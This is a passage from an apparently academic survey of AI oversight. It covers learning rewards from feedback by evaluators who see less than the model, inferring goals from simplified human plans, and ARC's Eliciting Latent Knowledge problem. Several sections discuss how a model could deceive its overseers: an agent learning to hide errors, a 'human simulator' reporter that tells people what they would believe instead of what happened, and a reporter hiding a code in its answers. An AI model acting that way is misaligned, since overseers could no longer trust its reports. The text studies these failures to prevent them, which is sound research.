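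All four grandmasters improved, but one of them by only one puzzle. The study had no control group of players who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the student network had done, so it is hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts, picked up AlphaZero's general style, or had easier puzzles in the last round. The scores may also understate what they learned, because several mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something more familiar. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level". That is a fair claim about what is possible, but with 52 puzzles before the teaching and 52 after, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

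The method teaches the overseer new concepts instead of sorting the model's concepts into ones the overseer already has. Examples conveyed the new concepts, so nobody had to name them, and the researchers could describe them only loosely by their links to known ideas such as space and king safety. A player who has learned one can tell apart two moves that used to look equally good. Learning concepts this way would let an overseer draw a distinction that their old concepts could not express, which no improvement in matching labels to activations can do.

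Chess makes it much easier than most subjects to test whether people have learned a concept from a model. AlphaZero's results against strong opponents are good evidence that its plans work, so agreeing with it more often is a reasonable sign that a player has learned something. If a model instead gave advice about a medical treatment whose effects take decades to appear, a doctor who came to agree with it might have learned a new concept or merely adopted the model's mistake. A test that counts agreement with the model would give the same score in both cases.

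## Human feedback when people track fewer features than the model

Few overseers will get the kind of lessons the grandmasters had. People usually have to judge a model's work in terms they already know, which may be coarser than the model's.

Suppose a coding agent fixes *a* bugs and introduces *b* new ones in each episode, and it keeps track of both numbers. The reviewer wants as many fixes and as few new bugs as possible, so the true value of an episode is *a* − *b*, but the reviewer sees only the number of edits, *a* + *b*. An episode with two fixes is worth 2, and an episode with two new bugs is worth −2. The reviewer sees two edits in both cases and gives both the same rating. More ratings don't help, because they only give a more accurate estimate of how the reviewer rates two edits.

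The rating itself depends on what the reviewer assumes. If the reviewer thinks four out of five edits are fixes, two edits look like 1.6 fixes and 0.4 new bugs, so the rating is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. A learner that takes the ratings at face value concludes that every edit is worth 0.6, and it trains the agent to make as many edits as possible. A learner that knows the reviewer's assumption avoids this conclusion but still can't work out what the reviewer wants:

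| Weight on a fix | Weight on a new bug | Predicted rating of two edits | Value of (2, 0) | Value of (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.2 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |

All four rows fit every rating the reviewer will ever give, including the last row, where a new bug is worth twice as much as a fix.

### What ratings can determine

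The framework of feature strengths and weights from Lang and Forré gives the exact conditions under which this happens. Let λ(x) list the true feature strengths in a course of events x, ε(o) the strengths the person believes when rating an observation o, and R the person's weights. Then

value(x) = λ(x) · R

rating(o) = ε(o) · R

The learner is given λ, ε and the ratings, and has to infer the value of every x. Let d be any change to the weights for which ε(o) · d = 0 for everything the person rates. Adding d to R leaves all the ratings the same but changes the value of x by λ(x) · d. Conversely, any two lists of weights that produce the same ratings differ by such a d. The ambiguity is therefore exactly the set of functions λ(x) · d. In the example, d can be any multiple of (1, −4), because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the ratings determine the value only up to adding a multiple of a − 4b.

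By the theorem, the ambiguity vanishes if every λ(x) is a weighted sum of the lists the person believed when rating. This is because multiplying both sides of λ(x) = Σ z(o) · ε(o) by R gives value(x) = Σ z(o) · rating(o), and the learner has every term on the right. If λ(x) is not such a sum, some d is perpendicular to all the believed lists but not to λ(x), so the value of x remains undetermined unless the learner has other information about the weights.

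The person can sometimes be wrong and still meet this condition. Suppose the reviewer sees one edit fail a test and recognises the failure as a new bug. The believed list is (0, 1) and the rating is −1, so the weight on new bugs is −1. Ordinary edits still get 0.6 each, so the weight w on a fix satisfies 0.8w − 0.2 = 0.6, and w is 1. The learner can now value (2, 0) at 2 and (0, 2) at −2, although the reviewer still rates them the same. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a reviewer overlooks a vulnerability in one program but spots one in another, and the ratings together are enough.

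A few ratings can be enough to learn a person's preferences when the features are known. In another of their examples, a child, Alice, rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. The stories contain different amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, and solving four equations shows that her weights on these features are −2, 2, 1 and −1. Three ratings would be enough if the learner already knew that a child's weights on scariness and moral lessons are always equal in size and opposite in sign.

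Symmetry can help in the same way. Lang and Forré describe a robot hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and can't see how high the hand or button is. A learner that allows any reward could give +1 for pressing in one scene and −1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image. The evaluator can't tell these scenes apart, so the two rewards cancel in every rating. If the learner assumes that turning or mirroring a scene doesn't change its value, the ambiguity disappears.

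### Using the model's features instead

In practice nobody can list all the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré show that a model's own features can sometimes take their place. Let λ̂(x) be the model's description of events, and let ε̂(o) describe the person's beliefs in the same features. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the model's description into the person's, so that Ψλ̂(x) = λ(x) for every x. If the same matrix also turns ε̂(o) into ε(o), then

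value(x) = λ̂(x) · ΨᵀR

rating(o) = ε̂(o) · ΨᵀR

A single list of weights on the model's features, ΨᵀR, therefore reproduces both the ratings and the true values. The learner can fit weights to the ratings with a linear probe without knowing Ψ or the person's features. For example, an agent might track edits and fixes instead of fixes and new bugs. Subtracting fixes from edits gives new bugs, so a translation exists and the learner can use the agent's features directly.

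The fitted weights are guaranteed to give the right values only if no ambiguity remains in the model's features. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity is at least as large as the ambiguity in the person's own features. A model with thousands of features may therefore need far more varied ratings than Alice's four.

Finding ε̂ is the hardest part. If the person only lacks evidence, the learner can run the model on exactly what the person saw. Ordinary reward modelling could easily do the same by training the reward model on the ratings with only what the person saw as input, then giving it the full record when it scores the policy. If the person also misunderstands what they see, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable checkpoint. They call this part speculative and report no experiments. A prompt may change what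 the model writes without changing its internal features, and an earlier checkpoint may miss different things than a person does. The probe results above also give some reason to doubt that one linear translation would work for every task, since directions that separated true statements from false ones on one task often failed on others.

### When the assumptions fail

The theory assumes that value is a weighted sum of features. Suppose two edits are harmless separately but leak passwords when combined. No weights on the individual edits can express this, so the learner needs another feature for the combination. Ten features make 45 pairs, and the ratings would have to cover every pair that matters.

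It also assumes that the person's features include everything that matters. If the reviewer's only concept is "number of edits", no weight on it can make (2, 0) worth 2 and (0, 2) worth −2. A learner that uses only this feature finds no ambiguity, because the ratings determine the feature's weight exactly. So a lack of ambiguity isn't evidence that the list of features is complete.

A wrong model of the person's beliefs can distort the learned weights even when the features are right. Suppose the reviewer thinks that only half of edits are fixes, and so rates ordinary edits at 0 and the recognised bug at −1. A learner that still assumes four out of five are fixes solves 0.8w − 0.2 = 0 and gets a weight of 0.25 for a fix. An agent that fixes three bugs and introduces one then scores −0.25, although its work is worth 2.

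Smaller errors do less damage here. If the reviewer's true figure were 78% instead of 80%, the learner would infer a weight of 0.95. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for people who form beliefs about whole sequences of events. When no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values, although the proportion can be large if the person's beliefs barely distinguish the features. For models of human behaviour in general, however, Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, construct small biases that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They then identify assumptions under which the error is again at most proportional. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a standard, slightly noisy planner did far more harm than the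 irrationality itself.

The learner can also have the coarser view. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model that reads only the current observation can't distinguish situations with different histories. The paper's method gives the reward model an estimate of the hidden state based on the whole history, but that estimate comes from a learned model of the environment and introduces errors.

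When people compare outputs instead of rating them, Lang and Forré's guarantee holds if the feature strengths always add up to the same total, which is not generally true of a language model's activations.

### Goals inferred from simplified plans

People's actions can also serve as feedback. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal by finding a reward that would make their actions sensible. It usually assumes that the person plans with a complete and accurate picture of the task.

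Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested a different account. In their model, a person chooses which obstacles to think about by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the number of obstacles:

value of a picture = usefulness of its plan − number of obstacles in it

In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of the obstacles the model predicted they would consider. The model also predicted which obstacles people remembered in mazes where some important obstacles lay far from the best path. These results measure memory rather than planning itself, but they suggest people leave out parts of a task even when everything is visible.

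A learner that ignores these omissions can infer the wrong goal. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) built three grids, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several square blocks. Some blocks had notches, lighter squares that a walker could pass through. Simulated walkers either knew about the notches or treated every block as solid. In two of the grids, the pink goal was reachable only through a notch. A walker who preferred pink but didn't know about the notches therefore went to pink once and yellow twice.

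A simplified calculation shows how a learner might interpret this behaviour. Suppose that 95% of the time, walkers go to the better of the goals they think they can reach, or to yellow if they think it is the only one. Suppose also that all the possibilities are equally likely beforehand.

| Walker | Probability of pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, knows about notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
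| Prefers yellow, knows about notches | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Prefers pink, doesn't know | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't know | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |

A learner that assumes everyone knows about notches considers only the first two rows and is 95% sure that the walker prefers yellow. A learner that considers all four rows is about 90% sure that the walker prefers pink, because the walker's only visit to pink was in the grid where any walker could see a way there.

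Rane and colleagues tested learners that used the full paths, but the outcome was the same. The learner that inferred only the goal was confidently wrong about this walker, while the one that inferred the goal and the picture together was right. The two learners did about equally well when the walker knew about notches.

A hundred people watched the same paths and answered questions about the notches and each walker's preferred goal. They got the goal right 98% or 99% of the time in three of the four cases and 70% of the time in the difficult one. Their answers correlated with the joint learner's at 0.97 and with the goal-only learner's at 0.76, though each correlation rests on only four points. The instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook notches and would always choose their favourite colour if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people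 can combine the two inferences, but not that they would think to do so unprompted.

Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much a learner can lose by ignoring the person's picture:

loss ≤ γ · r / (1 − γ)² · m

Here r is the largest reward in a single step, γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much future rewards count, and m measures how far the person's beliefs about what each action does differ from reality. The bound multiplies m by 90r when γ is 0.9 and by 9,900r when γ is 0.99. It gives a maximum rather than a prediction. When γ is 0.9, the bound is uninformative once m exceeds about 0.22, because two policies can never differ by more than 20r.

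A person may also fail to consider an option at all. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging instead. A learner that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the learner moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

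In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what drivers ignore, assuming the learner already knows their goal. They simulated 1,000 drivers on small grids and recovered tendencies to overlook ice or traffic cones fairly well from 125 trips per driver. Tendencies to overlook parked cars were harder to recover because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias had little effect on their driving. When the researchers tried to explain one driver's blind spot for ice as a liking for ice, the best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes never reached the goal. In a realistic simulator, they recovered other biases from about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver, but they have not yet tested the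 method on real people's driving.

Inferring the goal and the picture together requires assumptions about how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without such assumptions, any behaviour is compatible with any goal. Someone who walks to the pink goal may want to reach it and plan well, or may want to avoid it and plan as badly as possible. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve this, since reversing both the goal and the planning adds almost no complexity. Rane and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only two pictures of the grid and assuming that walkers planned sensibly within them. A learner in a real city would need to consider many more possible pictures, and observation alone can't justify the assumption that people plan sensibly.

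### What the remedies presuppose

The most direct remedy is to help the evaluator see more. If an assistant correctly marks each edit as a fix or a new bug, the reviewer rates (2, 0) at 2 and (0, 2) at −2, and ordinary training works. Lang and Forré cite studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and debates between models helped people answer questions about a text.

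This assumes that the assistant is honest or its claims are easier to check than the original work. If it marks every edit as a fix, the reviewer will rate two new bugs at 2, which is worse than the 1.2 without help. Using the coding agent as its own assistant raises the problem of training a model to report honestly what it represents.

Another option is to collect ratings only on cases people understand and rely on the learner to generalise. Lang and Forré cite evidence that language models trained on easy science and mathematics questions can do well on hard ones. This works only if every feature that matters appears in the easy cases and the learner attributes the ratings to the right features. Suppose that every new bug in the easy cases also makes a test fail. The ratings then fit a weight of −1 on new bugs and 0 on failed tests as well as they fit the reverse. Code with two hidden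 bugs that passes all the tests scores −2 under the first set of weights and 0 under the second. Someone also has to know which cases people understand, which is difficult because a reviewer who overlooks a leak gets no warning that the case was hard.

Flawed ratings can still be useful if training interprets them with a model of what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues tested this approach with simulated users in four small software-installation cases. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took the users' beliefs into account found it in three cases. In one of those, the user thought a silent log meant only a 10% chance that the installation had succeeded. Ordinary training therefore taught the assistant to print long logs that the user didn't want to read, while the belief-aware version kept the normal log. In the fourth case, both versions learned to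 hide errors because the feedback left the value of doing so ambiguous. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

In those tests, the learner knew the users' beliefs exactly. Real evaluators' beliefs can change, and they include beliefs about the agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A person who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference may send a less skilful car over the edge. In their study, simple prompts about the agent's abilities significantly changed which paths people preferred. A developer who knows how well the car drives could tell evaluators this before they compare the roads, which is easier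 than estimating what they believe afterwards.

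## Translating a model's knowledge into human terms

Telling evaluators what they need to know works only if a person knows it. When only the model has computed what its plan will do, people have to get that information from the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report facts that its internal computation reflects but its overseers can't observe.

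### The vault and the reporter

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an automated vault that guards a diamond. The vault has so many locks, sensors and other devices that its owner can't operate it, so an AI does. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owner rates predicted videos, a model learns to imitate the ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

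Some of the plans the search finds will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief replace it with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. If the predicted videos look the same, both plans get the same rating. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough search might find a plan that fools every camera.

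Yet the predictor's computation must reflect the theft somehow. To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief has left, the predictor has to account for the picture in front of the lens. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner could reject every plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the theft works.

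### Why two reporters get the same score

To work out what training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The person's net has variables such as "where the diamond is". A *direct translator* converts the values the predictor has worked out for its own variables into values for the person's variables. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

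| What happens | What the camera shows | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | Diamond | None | No | Yes |

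The argument that training can't tell the two apart goes as follows:

1. The reporter's score depends only on how well its answers match labels supplied by people.
2. People label only the cases where they are sure what happened, and in those cases they are right.
3. In every labelled case, what a person would believe is therefore also what happened.
4. The direct translator reports what happened, as far as the predictor has worked it out, and the human simulator reports what a person would believe.
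5. Both therefore give the same answers in every labelled case and get the same score.

The second premise is the most doubtful, but the problem gets worse if it fails. Suppose a thief fools the labellers in one case out of 1,000. The translator then matches 99.9% of the labels, while the simulator matches all of them. Truth probes trained on questions people can answer have the same weakness.

When the scores are equal, the outcome depends on what else training favours, such as simplicity. The simulator has to include a model of how people reason, which may be large but doesn't grow with the predictor. It needs only the video from the predictor, which is easy to find because it is the predictor's output. The translator has to find how the predictor represents the diamond, so a more complicated predictor may require a longer translator.

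### When the predictor has no "diamond"

Translation is easy for some predictors. Suppose the person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The translator can find the point where the diamond is and check which place contains it.

This works because the predictor still has a value that means "diamond". A predictor that tracks only atoms would need a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. Another predictor might forecast events from large social patterns and never represent individual robbers. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches in which the predictor's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and don't resemble anything we would call a concept. Lang and Forré translate between ontologies with a single matrix,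 which would be an unusually convenient case. How often the bad mismatches arise depends on whether capable models tend to form the same concepts as people, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

*ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the report, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty. The idea goes back at least to Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which considers an agent that replaces its own model of the world with a better one. If the agent's goal refers to things in the old model, it may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc suggested translating the goal using the mapping between old and new states that best preserves the effects of actions. Suppose a robot has the goal of reaching the second of four rooms along a corridor, then learns that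 there are five rooms. The end rooms match because the robot can go no further, but the old second room falls somewhere between the new second and third.

Finding such a mapping between a person's concepts and a model's is called ontology identification. It is harder than de Blanc's problem because nobody has written out either the person's model of the world or the network's. It is also unclear what would make a long, complicated mapping correct. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to receiving the program that runs our universe, along with the code that turns it into video. We might eventually find the part of the program that corresponds to a chair, and the match might seem obvious. But they want a procedure that would identify the right match for any predictor, and they don't have one.

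Even a correct translation can omit something important. Suppose a plan carried out in 1900 fills a fish tank with heavy water, which scientists had not yet discovered, and the fishkeeper asks whether the tank still contains water. "Yes" is the best available answer, but it doesn't tell the fishkeeper that the fish will die. The fishkeeper could still ask whether the fish will be alive next week. This suggests that people may not need words for everything a model represents, as long as they can ask about the effects they care about.

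### Better labels

One way to separate the two reporters is to label cases that would fool an ordinary observer. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives an answer that contradicts the operator's label.

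But a reporter could imitate a thorough person who checks all 100. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but training a network to predict may uncover knowledge faster than any process that also explains it to people. For example, AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold, and a system that could also explain why each one folds that way might take far more compute to train.

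A more ambitious proposal is to use human concepts to make the predictions from the start. Developers would search for the change to a person's own model of the world that lets the person predict the video best, rather than train a separate predictor. They would hope that the person learns about transistors, for example, and keeps the concepts "diamond" and "robber". But the best predictive model may contain neither concept, in which case the person could predict the video very well but would have no better way to label where the diamond is, and the original problem would return.

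### Penalizing the simulator

If labels can't separate the reporters, training could also penalize something about how the simulator works, such as its complexity, since it needs a whole model of human reasoning. Suppose that model takes 50 million parameters. If translation takes 5 million, a complexity penalty favours the translator. But if the predictor is so large and unfamiliar that translation takes 200 million, the same penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider this second case plausible even for a reporter that answers only one kind of question.

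"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats penalizing computation time as more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happens in the vault, and a translator can reuse that work, while a simulator has to work out separately what a person would infer. The penalty helps only if reproducing the person's inference takes enough computation in the training cases. Encrypted messages would not make suitable cases, because neither the translator nor the simulator could read them. The report leaves open whether a suitable dataset exists.

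Another penalty grows with how much of the predictor's computation the reporter uses. Suppose the predictor simulates events in 100 steps. A thief puts up a fake image and takes the diamond at step 20, and people notice when the image rips at step 90. The translator can answer using the first 20 steps, but the simulator needs the first 90 to determine what people will believe. The penalty therefore seems to favour the translator.

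The counterexample is a thief who takes control of the camera at step 10 and decides only at step 60 whether to steal the diamond. After step 10, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter could save 50 steps by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. When nobody can fool the labellers, this shortcut never gives a wrong answer, so training may favour it.

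The Alignment Research Center invited further proposals in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and awarded 32 prizes and 24 smaller awards, totaling $274,000. Several entrants noted that a simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos are identical, while a translator can even then tell a real diamond from a fake one. They therefore suggested rewarding answers that are hard to predict from the video.

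But a reporter can also make its answers unpredictable by guessing. Suppose a person who saw the video would be 70% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter could use some irrelevant detail of the predictor's internal state as a random number and answer "yes" 70% of the time. Its answers would then differ even when the videos were identical, and they would remain plausible to people, but they would not depend on whether the diamond was safe.

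A stronger version requires the answers to be useful to a second AI, which receives only the reporter's answers, in human terms, and tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from them. Random answers would make this difficult. However, the reporter could hide a code in its answers. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions that people can't check can carry 20 bits of information about anything, whatever the questions are about. Some entrants restricted the possible answers and required them to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that whenever tampering is possible, the reporter can still vary many details of a consistent story, including whether any tampering took place. It gave prizes to these proposals because defeating them requires the extra assumption that a reporter can find such a code with little computation.

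These counterexamples describe predictors that could exist but don't show how likely they are. Christiano and colleagues consider the worst case because a method that works while people can still catch an AI's tricks may fail soon after they no longer can. A more optimistic developer might expect honesty on easy questions to carry over to hard ones, and the counterexamples don't rule this out. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

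### Whether labels can fix a meaning

One objection is that matching the labels doesn't even show that the reporter has found the right part of the network. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that checks whether two particular variables in the predictor are equal. Suppose a predictor has 10,000 variables that switch on and off at random and are unrelated to the diamond. These form about 50 million pairs. The chance that the equality check on a given pair matches 20 yes-or-no labels is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so about 48 pairs will match all the labels by accident. Each of these pairs gives "diamond" a meaning that makes every label true. In this respect the problem is one of semantics, or how signs get their meaning, which *ELK Thought Dump* presents as the central issue.

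More labels can remove these accidents. With 40 labels, the expected number of accidental matches falls below 0.0001. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list some informal signs that a model knows something. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the diamond reliably and the model performs better because of it. A pair of random variables doesn't show this sign, because changing them would not affect the predicted video.

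These replies don't rule out an interpretation based on what people would say, because it fits any number of human labels. One suggested alternative is to train the reporter on the findings of researchers who study the internal workings of networks. The labels would then describe the network itself instead of the vault, but the reporter would also learn the researchers' mistakes.

Another objection is that a successful method would answer questions its labels can't settle. Suppose a method can start from any set of correctly labelled cases, never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and always answers at least one new case correctly. Developers could add the new case to the labels and run the method again. If they could continue until no cases were left, a few simple examples would settle every question about the diamond, including some that depend on what the owner values. For example,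 if someone replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy, a jeweller might say that it is still there, while a person who inherited it might disagree. Labels from ordinary burglaries don't show who is right.

But the method might keep adding cases of one kind forever and never reach the others. It also probably couldn't guarantee that every new label is correct. If each label has a 99.9% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 are all correct is about 37%. Repeating the method can't create information either, so if it did settle every case, the original labels and the method's assumptions must already have contained the answers.

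The most direct reply is to leave disputed cases out. Christiano and colleagues ask only for right answers to straightforward questions in unambiguous situations. A reporter could answer "unclear" about the copied diamond, and the AI could consider only plans that get a clear yes. This avoids most of the objection. However, the reporter still has to recognise which cases are unclear, and that may depend on what people care about.

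### The impossibility theorem

The theorem described earlier from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concerns evaluators who make mistakes during training, while the paper's main theorem covers evaluators who make none. The paper represents the world as variables linked by cause and effect, and the agent is asked for the value of one of them. An answer is honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the value the evaluator would consider most probable, so the human simulator is one example.

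The theorem concerns a training strategy T, an evaluator E and a set S of training distributions. A distribution specifies how likely different situations are, and S does not include all the possible ones. An agent is robustly capable on S if it earns the highest possible expected reward on every distribution in S. Suppose that:

- the training objective rewards answers that match E's best guess;
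- E never makes a mistake on S, but does on some distribution outside S;
- T is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S.

Then T may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two ways of scoring answers:

1. Let U give 1 point for the answer most likely to be true, given what the agent observes, and let V give 1 point for matching E's answer.
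2. E makes no mistakes on S, so the same behaviour is best under U and V there.
3. An agent that always does what is best under V is therefore robustly capable on S, and T may output it.
4. On some distribution outside S, E's answer differs from the most likely truth. The agent gives E's answer there and scores 0 under U.

An engineer might correctly label every program in a training set but miss a subtle bug in a program outside it. Suppose one agent predicts whether code works and another predicts what the engineer will say. They would get the same score in training but make different predictions about that program.

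The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training favours some networks over others even when they score equally, and it may happen to favour honest ones. But the paper counts a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem therefore limits what developers can guarantee by rewarding answers, and does not establish how often training produces an honest agent.

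The paper also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. The failure can therefore occur even if "diamond" means exactly the same thing to both, so a perfect translation between their concepts would not prevent it. If their concepts differ, the paper's definition of honesty may not apply, because the agent's model may not contain the variable in the question.

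Strategies that examine an agent's internal computation can avoid the theorem's limits if they can tell an honest agent from a simulator. Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursues this approach. *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director, describes an agenda of finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect misalignment. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a tool for checking whether an output looks good "for the right reasons". In the vault, the predicted video normally shows a diamond because there is one on the pedestal. If the video for a new plan shows a diamond for a different reason, the tool could raise an alarm without anyone having to find how the network represents the diamond. It might also raise false alarms when a harmless plan works in an unfamiliar way.

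### Experiments on questions with known answers

Harris, Corra and colleagues address part of the problem in language models in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). During training, they tell the model what kind of evaluator is judging it, and when they use the model, they describe a better evaluator. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on political writing from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with the point of view stated in each prompt. When they later asked for unbiased writing, an automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The model scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions prevented only part of the harm done by the biased examples.

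In their other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Approving a wrong answer earned a reward of *s*, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and rejecting it earned 1. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When it described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. The results varied a great deal between runs, and the model learned to follow the description in six of the nine.

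This is a mild test of generalization, because rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than approving it whenever *s* was below 1. Harris and colleagues present the method as a way to draw on the model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator, but the test also doesn't distinguish between the two reporters. Everyone knows the answers to one-digit sums, so a model that reports what it represents and a model that reports what a very careful person would say give the same answers. They would differ on a question that even a very careful person would get wrong.

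In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) try to recover answers that a model represents but does not give. For each question, their method compares the model's internal features when the question is followed by the correct answer and by wrong ones. It keeps the features that make the correct answer more likely when amplified, then amplifies them while the model answers. Park and colleagues tested the method partly on models that other researchers had trained to answer incorrectly. The paper reports an average accuracy of 84.7%, although the six results it lists for the method average 83.4%.

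The larger problem is that the procedure needs the correct answer to choose the features and to decide which to keep. Given a false answer, it would look for features that make that answer more likely, so its success doesn't show that the model represented the correct answer. The procedure also can't be applied as described to a question whose answer nobody knows, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault when the camera may be showing a false image.

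## Whether capable models come to represent the world alike

If all learners that predict the world well, including people, end up with much the same concepts, then a direct translator could be short, and most of an overseer's feedback would have a counterpart in the model. Two hypotheses propose versions of this convergence.

### Reasons to expect convergence

Most details of a system make no difference far away from it. To predict when a bus will reach the next stop, it helps to know its position, speed and route, but not how the molecules in its tyres are moving. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most systems have short summaries like this, people's concepts are those summaries, and a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) argues that short summaries must often exist, because science could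 not otherwise work as it does. Wentworth's project to test the hypothesis ultimately aimed to produce an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard format.

People are a partial counterexample to the idea that capable models come to represent the world alike. Their brains are nearly identical, yet languages divide up colours differently and academic disciplines use different concepts to describe the same events. If several summaries of a system are good enough, the one a learner uses could depend on what it needs to predict.

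In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives, including some that see only images and some that see only text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. They gave three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

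They also derive convergence for an idealized world, in which learners observe a sequence of events and learn which observations tend to occur close together. For the kind of learner they consider, the similarity between observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

similarity(a, b) = log( P(a | b) / P(a) )

where P(a | b) is the probability of finding a near b. If a turns up 1% of the time in general but 50% of the time near b, the similarity is log 50, or about 3.9. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. The pictures then have the same probabilities as the sentences, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only text arrive at the same similarities. Real data don't match up this neatly. Thousands of pictures fit the sentence "a dog on a beach", and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that an image can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech.

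### How researchers measure similarity

Two models' activations can't be compared number by number, because the first activation in one has no particular connection to the first in the other. Researchers instead give both models the same items and compare how each model relates the items to one another. Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement finds the k items closest to each item i in each model and counts how many the two lists share:

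agreement = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose two models each place six words along a line:

| Word | Position in model A | Position in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 20 |
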